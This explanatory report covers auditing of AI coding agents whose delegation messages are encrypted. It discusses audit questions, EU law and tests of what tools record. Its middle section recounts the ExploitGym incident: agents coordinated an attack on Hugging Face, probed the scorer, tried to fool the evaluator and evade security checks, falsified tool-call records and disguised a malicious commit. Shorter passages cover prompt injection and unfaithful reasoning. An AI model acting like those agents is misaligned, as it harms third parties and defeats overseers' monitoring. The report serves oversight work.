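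The result does not directly apply to someone tapping a Codex connection, because agents in Agent2Agent traffic have different addresses, whereas every Codex subagent on a developer's machine connects to OpenAI. Someone with the session file is best placed to draw such inferences about Codex, because the file contains agent paths, task names and readable tool calls.

That person may be an auditor, who would welcome the same inferences, but these inferences reveal little. Identifying one of eight equally likely task types yields three bits of information. The auditor might learn that the subagent's job was to inspect code, but not that its instructions included "Do not edit any file".

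### Continuing without storage, and detecting changes

According to OpenAI's API reference, encrypted reasoning is meant for continuing a conversation without storage, and the sample programs in OpenAI's guide to hosted subagents also run with storage off. The adversary here is anyone who might get at data on OpenAI's servers, such as an intruder, a curious employee or a litigant with a court order. OpenAI stops them by not keeping the data, whether or not the client's copy is encrypted.

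An operator can keep a readable copy without weakening this protection, because OpenAI stores nothing more than before. But an intruder or a court might also reach that copy. An organisation would therefore have a reason to refuse the copy if it chose zero data retention to avoid a lasting record anywhere, but not if it only wanted to keep data away from OpenAI.

Preventing tampering is a better reason to use some cryptography, and *Codex Is Still Open Source* lists message integrity among outsiders' theories about the change. In Codex, the delegation message travels from OpenAI's server to the developer's machine and back before the subagent's model receives it. Malware on that machine could delete the word "not" from "Do not edit any file". With authenticated encryption, the server attaches a short check value computed with its secret key and rejects any message that no longer matches it.

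The server could attach the same kind of check value to readable text, so the developer could read the message and any change would still be detectable. The risk of tampering therefore justifies the check but not the secrecy. A separate audit copy wouldn't weaken the check either, as long as the subagent still works from the original. Someone who altered the copy could deceive an auditor but could not redirect the subagent.

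An integrity check also doesn't detect whether the original message was harmful. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or source file that the parent agent reads, and the parent may then write a harmful task itself. The server would encrypt that task like any other, and it would pass the check. Having a person or program read the message before the subagent acts offers the best chance of stopping it, but only the provider can do this if the message is encrypted under the provider's key.

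### When the customer is the suspect

So far the operator's copy has done little or no harm, but a competitor could use one for distillation. It could open an ordinary account, give Codex thousands of programming tasks and save what the parent agent tells its subagents. Another model could then train on each request and the delegation messages it produced, learning how to divide work and what to tell each worker. The Decoder reports that this kind of text is valuable for training and can help bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one. It also mentions an unconfirmed suspicion that Zhipu AI distilled its open model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

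Until the training starts, the competitor behaves much like any heavy user. Both have paid accounts, and both would receive the same log. A copy is good evidence for an auditor because it gives the exact words of the task beside the request that led to them, and it is a good training example for the same reason. A provider cannot give the text to every customer who might need an audit and also withhold it from every customer who might be a competitor, so Vaughan's claim that the two concerns are orthogonal does not hold here.

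The encryption probably protects the provider less than one might think. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent others from copying its reasoning ability, because they can train on a synthetic substitute inferred from what the model does reveal. Codex leaves the user's request and the subagent's commands and results readable, and a competitor could have another model reconstruct a plausible version of the delegated task from them. The paper tested reasoning rather than delegation, so this is an inference from a similar case. The encryption still has some value, since reconstruction takes extra work and yields only an approximation, and a provider may be content to make copying slower and more expensive.

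Encryption of this kind can hinder an auditor more than a competitor. A competitor may be able to train on a plausible reconstruction of the messages, but an auditor can't treat it as evidence of what the parent agent actually sent.

A provider might also want to protect its prompting methods. *Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions the theory that OpenAI is guarding the prompts it uses to split up and coordinate work. But in Codex, the parent model rather than OpenAI's engineers writes the delegation messages during the run. Any trade secret in them would be in habits the model learned in training, or in fragments of hidden instructions that it repeats. OpenAI already publishes the standing instructions that its server gives to hosted subagents, so it evidently does not consider all such text secret.

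Training a model by distillation takes a great many examples, so a provider could let auditors see a small number of messages on request without giving a competitor much. Sharing even a small sample is riskier if the provider wants to protect a prompting technique, which may be clear from two or three messages.

Resellers are the last adversary in the table, and again it is only a guess that OpenAI has them in mind. A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, for example to people in countries that the provider does not serve. The reseller's server decrypts every request, forwards it under its own account and can save the traffic to sell as training data. Its customers may run the standard Codex client and believe they are connected directly to OpenAI. Encryption in transit doesn't help, because the reseller is one of the two ends of the connection. Encryption under OpenAI's key hides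 the delegation messages from the reseller, but the reseller can still read the users' prompts, the tool calls and the code.

If OpenAI sent a plaintext audit copy along with the ciphertext, the reseller would collect that too. Encrypting the copy to a key registered by the operator would not keep it from the reseller, because OpenAI knows only the account holder, here the reseller, who would therefore be the one to register the key.

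These conflicts all arise only if the customer can open the copy. If only an outside auditor held the key, OpenAI could allow an audit without giving the same text to every account holder. But the developer trying to find out why a subagent deleted part of a README still couldn't read the task.

### Two conjectures about OpenAI's motive

The Decoder sets out a commercial explanation, distillation, and what it considers an equally plausible and simpler one, privacy. Both are conjecture.

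The commercial explanation fits OpenAI's practice of withholding raw reasoning from users, since a delegation message could reveal some of the same thinking. OpenAI also made encryption compulsory in Codex for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model and presumably the least worth copying. But the hosted feature encrypts Luna's messages too, so the difference in Codex may have more to do with which protocol each model uses. And if OpenAI wanted to hide how its agents work together, it left a lot visible, since Codex users can still read the subagents' commands and results.

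Under the privacy explanation, OpenAI extended the encryption it already used for reasoning and compacted conversations to delegation messages. These messages also have to persist between requests, so engineers might well have reused the same method without thinking about competitors. The AgentLeak results suggest that such messages are worth protecting, and encrypting them on a developer's disk offers some protection if the file is lost or leaked. But the user's prompts and the tool results are stored beside them in plaintext, often with the same private data. Privacy measures also don't usually prevent customers from reading text derived from their own data.

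*Codex Is Still Open Source* also lists the possibility that OpenAI wanted to unify its server-side multi-agent service. A shared message format would explain the change even if OpenAI had no concerns about competitors or privacy, and it would fit a protocol still under development.

The most informative fact so far is that a contributor declined the changes requested in issue 28058, which included a readable local copy. OpenAI would have an obvious reason to object to a copy that the operator chooses to keep and protect if it feared distillation, but little reason if it cared only about privacy or about continuing conversations without storage. The refusal is therefore evidence for the commercial explanation, but only slight evidence, because the contributor's stated reason was that the protocol was unfinished, and engineers often turn down reasonable requests on unfinished software.

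An operator negotiating with OpenAI could learn more about why it encrypts the traces by asking separately whether it would allow a copy that the operator can read and whether it would allow one that only an independent auditor can read. If OpenAI refused the first but accepted the second, that would suggest the encryption is meant to prevent distillation or protect trade secrets. If it accepted both, the operator could have the audit trail back and would no longer need to know the reason for the encryption.

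## Decide what the record has to show

An operator can account for what its agents did without reading every delegation message. Codex leaves task names, agent paths, commands and results readable, and these are enough to answer some questions. Before asking OpenAI for a readable copy of the messages, or building one, the operator should work out which questions it can't answer from the parts it can already read.

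### Five questions for the record

In *Auditing Agents Under NIS2, DORA, and the EU AI Act*, Hasbini (2026) argues that European regulators expect an organisation to reconstruct who or what authorised an agent's action, what the authority covered, when it expired and how its limits held as one agent delegated to another. Vaughan's list in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026) is similar: who authorised the action, what context the agent had, what it decided and whether the decision followed policy. Neither list has legal force. The table applies five questions drawn from them to the README task.

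| Question | Evidence that answers it | What the log shows if the messages are encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task? | The user's prompt, metadata linking each agent to its parent, and the text of any permission given during the run | The developer asked for a diagram and `/root` started a subagent |
| What was the subagent told? | Message text, and any conversation the parent passed on | A task name and ciphertext |
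| What did it know? | Metadata on the conversation it inherited, the results of its tool calls, and the text of messages it received | It read the server code and the README |
| What did it do? | Tool calls and results, checked against the changed files | It deleted the installation instructions |
| Did it stay within its instructions? | Message text and tool calls together | The deletion, but no instruction to compare it with |

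Metadata provides only partial evidence of a subagent's authority. It links the subagent to `/root`, and so to the developer's request, but it can't show permission that one agent gave another during the run, such as a parent agent's "Yes" to removing the old sections.

The subagent's information about the developer's wishes depends on how much of the parent agent's conversation it received. If it received only the delegation message, an auditor who can't read that message can't tell whether the subagent was careless or misinformed.

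Operators can depend less on message text by putting their own rules in the agents' settings. If the settings bar agents from writing outside one folder, an auditor can check every edit against that rule from the tool calls alone. The auditor would still need the message text to check compliance with an instruction that a parent agent wrote for one task, such as "Do not edit any file".

An audit may need all five answers, while debugging and oversight often need fewer. Vaughan adds that even when nothing has failed, a team that rewrites its standing instructions needs to see how the parent agent divides up work as a result.

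None of the five questions covers why an agent acted as it did, though people responsible for agents often want to know. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft specification for records of agent conversations, argues that as interactions between agents grow more complex, it becomes more important to understand their decisions and reasoning afterwards. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much readable text can help explain an agent's actions.

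### What the Hugging Face investigators could read

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many of them used an improvised message board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, did its own investigation. Its account, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from logs on a code sandbox that the attacker had used. Readable tool calls provide roughly this kind of evidence.

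In the second investigation, the investigators could read the agents' own words. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them file fragments, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces. The entries contained about 63,000 individual messages and 6,000 files.

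They concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board during the period they studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models for which Codex encrypts delegation messages.

| Finding | Main evidence | Did it need message or reasoning text? |
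|---|---|---|
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | Credentials, a server name and an outside account that turned up in both companies' investigations | No |
| What the attackers did on Hugging Face's systems | Logged actions | No |
| How many agents took part | Transcripts of individual agents | Probably not, if each agent's tool calls were available |
| Most agents wanted information about the benchmark's scorer | Reasoning traces | Yes |
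| Some agents assigned work to others | Messages | Yes |
| Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others | Messages and reasoning traces | Yes |
| One agent dropped a plan after another objected | Messages and reasoning traces | Yes |

Investigators did not need to read any messages to identify the attackers, because they could match credentials and a server name. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

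### Motive and coordination

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. That was a reasonable inference from the agents' actions and the common view in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that many agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag and went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how it would be scored. These agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find out how the scorer worked, for instance from records of earlier test runs. An agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for information about the scorer might download the same private dataset, so an auditor can't distinguish them using only a log of downloads.

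To estimate how common each motive was, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they think the two motives are often hard to separate.

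OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning traces, but its report describes the agents as looking for solutions. So investigators can interpret the same traces differently even when they can read them. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better because it accounts for why agents that already had the flag carried on. The two accounts may differ partly in emphasis, since OpenAI also reports that the models tried to trick the evaluator into thinking they had not cheated.

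The evidence on coordination is clearer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. In Codex, the metadata would show which agents exchanged messages, but not which messages were assignments or what the assigned work was.

Text also explains events that an auditor would misread from tool calls alone. One agent announced that it would try an action that might crash its own run, so the others could learn from the result. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, which would look like an ordinary failure in a log of tool calls.

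In another case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. The investigators also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did. A log of actions would not include the emails or alerts that these agents considered but never sent.

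The investigators' confidence depended on having nearly all of the text. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but these turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They could not establish which agents had written and read which messages until they had the final set.

They tested how complete that set was by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the transcripts cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. Much of the rest is missing because the agents' working environments reset or the transcripts were cut short.

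An operator whose Codex log contains encrypted messages is in a position closer to Hugging Face's than to Wijk and colleagues'. The operator can establish what the agents did from the commands and results, but has to infer why. A readable copy of the delegation messages would help the operator assess coordination and authority, but it would not include the raw reasoning, which was the main evidence on motive and which OpenAI does not give to customers.

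Readable messages also do not ensure that anyone acts on them in time. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using one during an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

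Some oversight may be possible without the messages. In an optional mode, Codex has a second model review tool calls that need extra permissions before running them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These are the company's own results on an incident it already understood, but they suggest that an overseer can catch many harmful steps without knowing who ordered them.

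### Why a readable message may still mislead

A delegation message is the subagent's input, so a faithful copy establishes what the subagent was told, even if the parent had bad reasons or didn't give its real ones. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is the model's account of its own decision, which may be wrong or incomplete.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader of the trace would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that produced it. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

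The problem seems unlikely to go away. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning had become harder to monitor with its model GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) relays Greenblatt's observation that the agents in the July incident reasoned and communicated in natural language, but future models might not. If they don't, even an unencrypted copy of a message would be of little use to an auditor who couldn't understand it.

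A trace with no incriminating statements is also weak evidence, and an auditor can rely on it less safely than on a trace that contains one. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks but only rarely about how to avoid detection by humans, and they warn that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

The agents could also have believed what they wrote and been wrong. In trying to understand the scorer, they assumed throughout that it would read their transcripts. The investigators believe OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags they had calculated. The traces are good evidence of what the agents assumed, but an auditor would need another source to learn how the test worked.

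Other text was false. One agent described a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". A subagent could send its parent a report that sounds just as harmless, so an auditor would have to compare the report with the commands the subagent ran.

It can also be uncertain who wrote a message. Anyone on the message board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Codex is better in this respect because it shows the sender and recipient in separate fields, but an auditor still needs to know whether the server filled in those fields or an agent could have written them.

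Records of tool calls need checking too. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of a tool call. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The falsification was evident from the agent's reasoning, where it then noted that the test had worked. All the cases they found were small experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

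OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both accounts can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report confirms that they are. For an operator, the safest evidence of what an agent did comes from a system the agent could not alter, such as the server that received its requests.

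People may also have to rely on AI to read the record. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Greenblatt, quoted by Kahn, complained that the analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

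Kahn concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning may not be a very effective defence. The investigation supports this only indirectly, because reconstructing the motives of hundreds of agents is harder than noticing that one agent has just written that an action is out of scope. Many agents in this incident did write that. But an audit is more like the reconstruction, so an operator who plans to have a model read the logs should expect to check the passages behind any serious conclusion.

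### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to these dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Some commentators had treated Codex's missing messages as an imminent legal problem. Vaughan, for example, incorrectly wrote on 24 July that full enforcement for high-risk systems would begin on 2 August 2026.

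The August deadline was still law on 24 July, but the EU institutions had reached political agreement on 7 May to postpone it. Vaughan's article of 25 July still opens with the August deadline and gives the new date, December 2027, only later.

The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. In ordinary use of Codex, OpenAI would be the provider and its customer, the operator, would be the deployer. But under Article 25, an operator that turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system can become the provider of that system and take on the provider's duties.

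| Article | Main responsibility | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
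| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, assign oversight to competent people, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. According to Vaughan, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

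### Most coding agents are probably not high-risk

These duties apply only if the system is high-risk, and software development is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers areas such as employment, education, access to credit, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure. An AI system can otherwise be high-risk only if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

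Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what the system itself is for. Vaughan calls it "straightforward" to argue that a coding tool is high-risk if a team uses it to build safety-critical software, medical device firmware or financial systems, but that argument relies on the purpose of what the team builds. An AI model that runs inside an infusion pump and sets the dose might well be a safety component, while a coding agent that helps write the pump's firmware does not become part of the pump. Other law may require the manufacturer to document how it developed the firmware, but that would not make the coding agent high-risk.

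On 1 August, Daniel Vaughan (2026) described the exposure of ordinary development work under the Act as "near-zero". In an earlier, more cautious article, Vaughan (2026) rated the regulatory risk of screening CVs as high and that of assessing code to evaluate developers as medium. Vaughan proposed asking whether the agent's output materially influences a consequential decision about a person.

Whether a system makes decisions about particular people is a useful test for employment, since Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate workers' performance. An operator that uses Codex to find bugs in its developers' code is probably outside the annex, but it may well be covered if it has the same agents score each developer for promotion. The test is too narrow for critical infrastructure, where an AI safety component can be high-risk without making a decision about a particular person.

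### Does Article 12 require the message text?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to have a level of traceability appropriate to their purpose. A system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article does not mention messages between agents. Vaughan maintains that the logs must record inputs, outputs and decision points in enough detail for "full traceability", but Article 12 does not contain that standard.

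The article does specify what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. Because that requirement applies to only one kind of system, the rest of the article is hard to read as imposing a general duty to keep every input.

The log may still have to include some messages to serve its purposes. Suppose a company uses agents to screen job applications, and the parent agent tells a subagent, "Leave out anyone with a career gap." The tool calls show that the subagent opened 200 CVs and returned 40. An investigator might detect the rule by comparing the two groups, but the message contains the rule itself. Without that message, the log lacks the event most relevant to identifying the risk.

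It is harder to say whether ciphertext would be enough. An operator that keeps the encrypted message has arguably kept the log, as Article 26 requires. But Article 26 also requires the operator to monitor the system, and Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. An operator can't interpret an entry that only the provider can decrypt. Article 14's human oversight requirement is another reason to doubt that ciphertext is enough, because a person overseeing the screening system could hardly judge its shortlist without knowing the rule behind it.

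The case for readable messages in a high-risk system is therefore stronger under Articles 13, 14 and 26 together than under Article 12 alone. This is still an interpretation. The duties do not yet apply, so no regulator has had to decide whether a provider could meet them another way, such as by decrypting messages for the deployer on request.

### Data protection law already applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any personal data within its scope, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 5, an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). It must also be able to show that it complies with both principles.

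An operator would struggle to justify keeping every delegation message indefinitely in case an auditor might want it. In the AgentLeak tests, agents often passed on far more personal data than a task needed, and a complete archive would preserve the excess. But the GDPR doesn't prohibit keeping a readable copy. If an operator can name the questions an auditor must be able to answer from the copy, it has a basis for deciding what to include.

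An auditor often needs the instruction but not the personal details. If a parent agent tells a subagent, "Book an appointment for Maria Keller and do not disclose her diagnosis", the auditor can check whether the subagent complied even if a placeholder replaces the patient's name. But if the dispute is about whether the parent named the right patient, redacting the name removes the evidence needed to settle it.

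Keeping only ciphertext doesn't avoid the problem, because the encrypted message may contain the same name and diagnosis, and an operator who can't read it can't judge whether keeping it is necessary. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, but an operator can't search an encrypted field for a name.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent, so the operator has to choose a retention period and be able to justify it. A week may be enough for debugging, but auditing a yearly release may require keeping the record for much longer.

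## Test what an agent tool still records

Once an operator knows which messages an audit needs, they have to check whether the tool keeps them. The documentation may describe an earlier version, and the settings may not show that anything has changed, as Codex users discovered in the summer of 2026. A quick and more reliable check is to have a parent agent include a unique, harmless phrase in a delegation message, then search for that phrase everywhere the tool might have stored the message.

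### The marker test

The phrase should not appear in the user's own prompt. If it did, a search of the session file would find it there even when the delegation message was unreadable. The prompt can instead give the parent agent the parts of the phrase and ask it to join them. For the README project, it might read:

> Start one subagent without a copy of this conversation and have it count the headings in the README. Begin its task with a code made by joining "copper", "lantern" and "4827" with hyphens. Then copy in the first 600 characters of the README, and end with a second code made the same way from "copper", "lantern" and "9306". Tell the subagent to report both codes with underscores instead of hyphens. Do not write the codes anywhere else.

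In a successful test, `copper-lantern-4827` appears only in the delegation message. The subagent's reply contains `copper_lantern_4827`, which is good evidence that the subagent received the code. The test includes the second code because some tools truncate long messages.

1. Use a copy of a real project with the team's usual settings. Note the tool's version, the model, the login method and the date.
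2. Send the prompt and confirm that a subagent started. OpenAI tells users that Codex starts one only when they explicitly ask. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model may do the work itself unless the user selects a subagent by typing @ and its name, according to Anthropic.
3. Check the reply for both codes with underscores. If either is missing, run the test again, because a failed delivery says nothing about what the tool records.
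4. Exit the program normally. Codex sends its telemetry (the records a program exports to a monitoring system) in batches and sends the remainder when it shuts down, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains, so an early search may miss the last batch.
5. Search for the exact hyphenated codes in the session files, the screen display, the exported telemetry, the provider's dashboard and any export available to an administrator. Open each record that matches, and note which field contains the code and which agent wrote it.
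6. Repeat with new codes for a follow-up task, a reply, and a message sent after closing and resuming the session. Then compact the conversation and search for the earlier codes again.

An auditor can test a reply by swapping the roles, so that the subagent joins the parts and the parent reports the code with underscores to the user.

The search has to cover more than the main session file, because Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript separately, in a `subagents` folder under the session's folder. After a Claude Code subagent finishes successfully, the user has 30 seconds to open its transcript from the task list. In Codex, the `/agent` command switches between the subagents' conversations.

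### An illustrative grid

The results below are for an imaginary tool that encrypts tasks but not replies. "Found" means the hyphenated code was readable in the right field.

| Message | Session files | Screen | Telemetry | Provider's dashboard | Administrator's export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Ciphertext | Task name only | Ciphertext | No record | Ciphertext |
| Follow-up task | Ciphertext | No record | Ciphertext | No record | Ciphertext |
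| Subagent's reply | Found | Found | Found | No record | Found |
| Reply after resuming the session | Found | Found | Found | No record | No record |
| First reply, after compaction | Found | Summary only | Found | No record | Found |

The code is readable in 10 of the 25 cells. Ten of the 15 gaps are in the first two rows, where the code isn't readable anywhere, so this operator can't establish what any subagent was told. The other five gaps matter less because the same reply is readable elsewhere.

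But an outside auditor who receives only the administrator's export, and has no access to the developers' laptops, is missing three of the five messages. The operator should therefore count the gaps in the column for the records the auditor will have.

### Matches and gaps that mislead

The parent agent may not pass on the code as written. According to Anthropic, Claude writes the task prompt itself even when a Claude Code user names the subagent. If Claude writes the code with underscores in that prompt, the subagent's reply will look right, but a search for the hyphenated code will find nothing, even though the task may be readable. When an exact search fails, the operator should search for `4827` alone and check whether any match is in the task field.

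The opposite error occurs when the subagent repeats the code, for example by putting `copper-lantern-4827` in a shell command or a file. Both Codex and Claude Code can save commands in readable form. A script that only counts matches would then report that the tool records delegation messages, when the match came from a tool call.

A subagent that inherits the parent's conversation, which Claude Code calls a fork, can also spoil the test because it can build the code from the user's prompt even if the delegation message left the code out. From version 2.1.302, Claude can start forks on its own by default. Testers can avoid this by selecting a named subagent or setting `CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT` to 0 for the test.

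Some fields exist but contain nothing useful. A script that checks only whether a field exists would pass Codex's blank `content` field, and one that also checks for blanks would still pass a field containing only a placeholder. Hyrax's *Codex Encrypted Sub-Agent Prompts* (2026) reports that in July, Codex session files began to contain an empty HTML comment in place of a summary of the model's reasoning. One contributor checked 3,467 session files and found the placeholder in 194. An OpenAI engineer said the placeholder was unintentional and a fix had shipped, but some users still had no detailed summaries the next day.

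The monitoring system can lose text that the agent tool exported correctly. Claude Code sends the user's prompt in an attribute called `prompt`, alongside another called `prompt.id`. Some systems interpret the dot as nesting, store `id` inside an object called `prompt`, and may then discard the prompt text. Anthropic added a second copy of the text, `prompt_text`, in version 2.1.287 to avoid this.

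Transcripts can also be missing because they were deleted with age. Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default, so an empty folder from last quarter doesn't show that the tool never saved them.

### Telemetry that leaves out the text

Codex and Claude Code both support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting telemetry. It divides the data into metrics (such as the number of tokens used), logs (individual events) and traces (sets of linked, timed operations). A trace in this sense is narrower than the full record of a run.

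OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which give common names to items such as token counts and messages. Recording message content is optional under these conventions, so a product can follow them without exporting any message text. An auditor who needs delegation messages therefore can't rely on a vendor's statement that its product "supports OpenTelemetry."

A tool can support OpenTelemetry without using its standard attribute names. Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't set the `gen_ai.usage` attributes from OpenTelemetry's conventions, and that its input count excludes tokens read from or written to a cache, which the conventions include. A dashboard that reads only the standard attributes might show no usage for a session that ran normally.

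Claude Code's telemetry is off until the operator configures it, and even then it omits most text. The table lists what each setting should add, according to Anthropic's description of the telemetry events. The delegation message is an argument of the tool call that starts the subagent, which explains several of the entries.

| Setting | Parent's task | Subagent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Event export on, no content settings | Size only | Length only |
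| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES=1` | Missing, since this event excludes tool calls | Up to 60 KB |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` | First 512 characters | Length only |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1`, with traces on | Missing | Missing, since it doesn't cover the tool that starts subagents |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=1` | In the request and response bodies, each cut at 60 KB | The same |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES=file:<dir>` | In full, in files on the developer's machine | The same |

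An operator could easily turn on the second setting, see the subagents' replies arrive and assume that the tasks were there too. The third setting could also mislead an operator, because it cuts off the end of long tasks, where parent agents often put restrictions. A 600-character task that ends with "Do not edit any file" would reach the monitoring system without that sentence. The marker test would find the first code but not the second.

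Only the last setting keeps long messages whole. It also copies the entire conversation, including tool results, to a directory the operator chooses. The operator must then set up another program to collect the files.

The effect of these variables also depends on where the operator sets them. Claude Code ignores `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` in a project's own settings files, so committing it to the repository has no effect. But a project's settings can switch off an export by setting its exporter to `none`, unless a higher-priority source, such as the organisation's managed settings, sets the exporter. An empty folder on the administrator's machine would not have the same project settings, which is one reason to run the test in a real project.

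Third-party guides to Claude Code may name options that don't exist. Programs usually ignore environment variables they don't recognise, so an invented option produces no error. The operator should look up each name and its minimum version in Anthropic's documentation, then run the marker test with the option on and off. If the results are the same, the option has no effect on delegation messages.

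### Reasoning in Claude and Gemini

A marker test can't recover Claude's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the API returns either a summary or an empty field, together with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called `signature`. The client sends this copy back unchanged, much as Codex does with its encrypted reasoning. By default, all Claude 5 and later models return the empty field, as do some earlier ones such as Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.6 and older models return a summary.

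That default explains why users have been surprised to find no reasoning text in their logs. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching Claude Code's session logs for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

The operator can turn on readable summaries of the reasoning, but a different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. If a code from the reasoning is missing from the summary, the second model may have left it out. Claude Code also removes the reasoning from the raw request and response bodies, regardless of other settings.

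Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) reports tests in which the encrypted fields authenticated one another, so changing one or swapping it for one from another block caused an error. Everything else could be altered. This further weakens the readable summary as evidence, because someone could edit it in a saved conversation and the API would still accept the conversation.

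A tester should not get around this by asking Claude to include its reasoning in its answer. Anthropic warns that on several current models the API may refuse such a request and label it `reasoning_extraction`. A test prompt that asks for the reasoning along with the marker could fail just because of that refusal.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar approach for Gemini models, in which the client receives encrypted representations of the model's reasoning and must return them unchanged. With Gemini 3 models, the API rejects a request during function calling if a required signature is missing, even at the lowest thinking setting. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* adds that a signature can appear in any part of a response, including ordinary text and function calls.

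A signature beside a function call doesn't make the call's arguments unreadable, because the operator's program must have those arguments to run the function. If a Gemini agent delegates work through such a function, the program should be able to save the task as plaintext. But removing the unreadable signatures from a log may make it unusable for resuming the session, so an operator who wants both a log without signatures and the option to resume has to keep two copies. Products built on Gemini may differ in what they save to disk, so each needs its own marker test.

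### When the operator runs the framework

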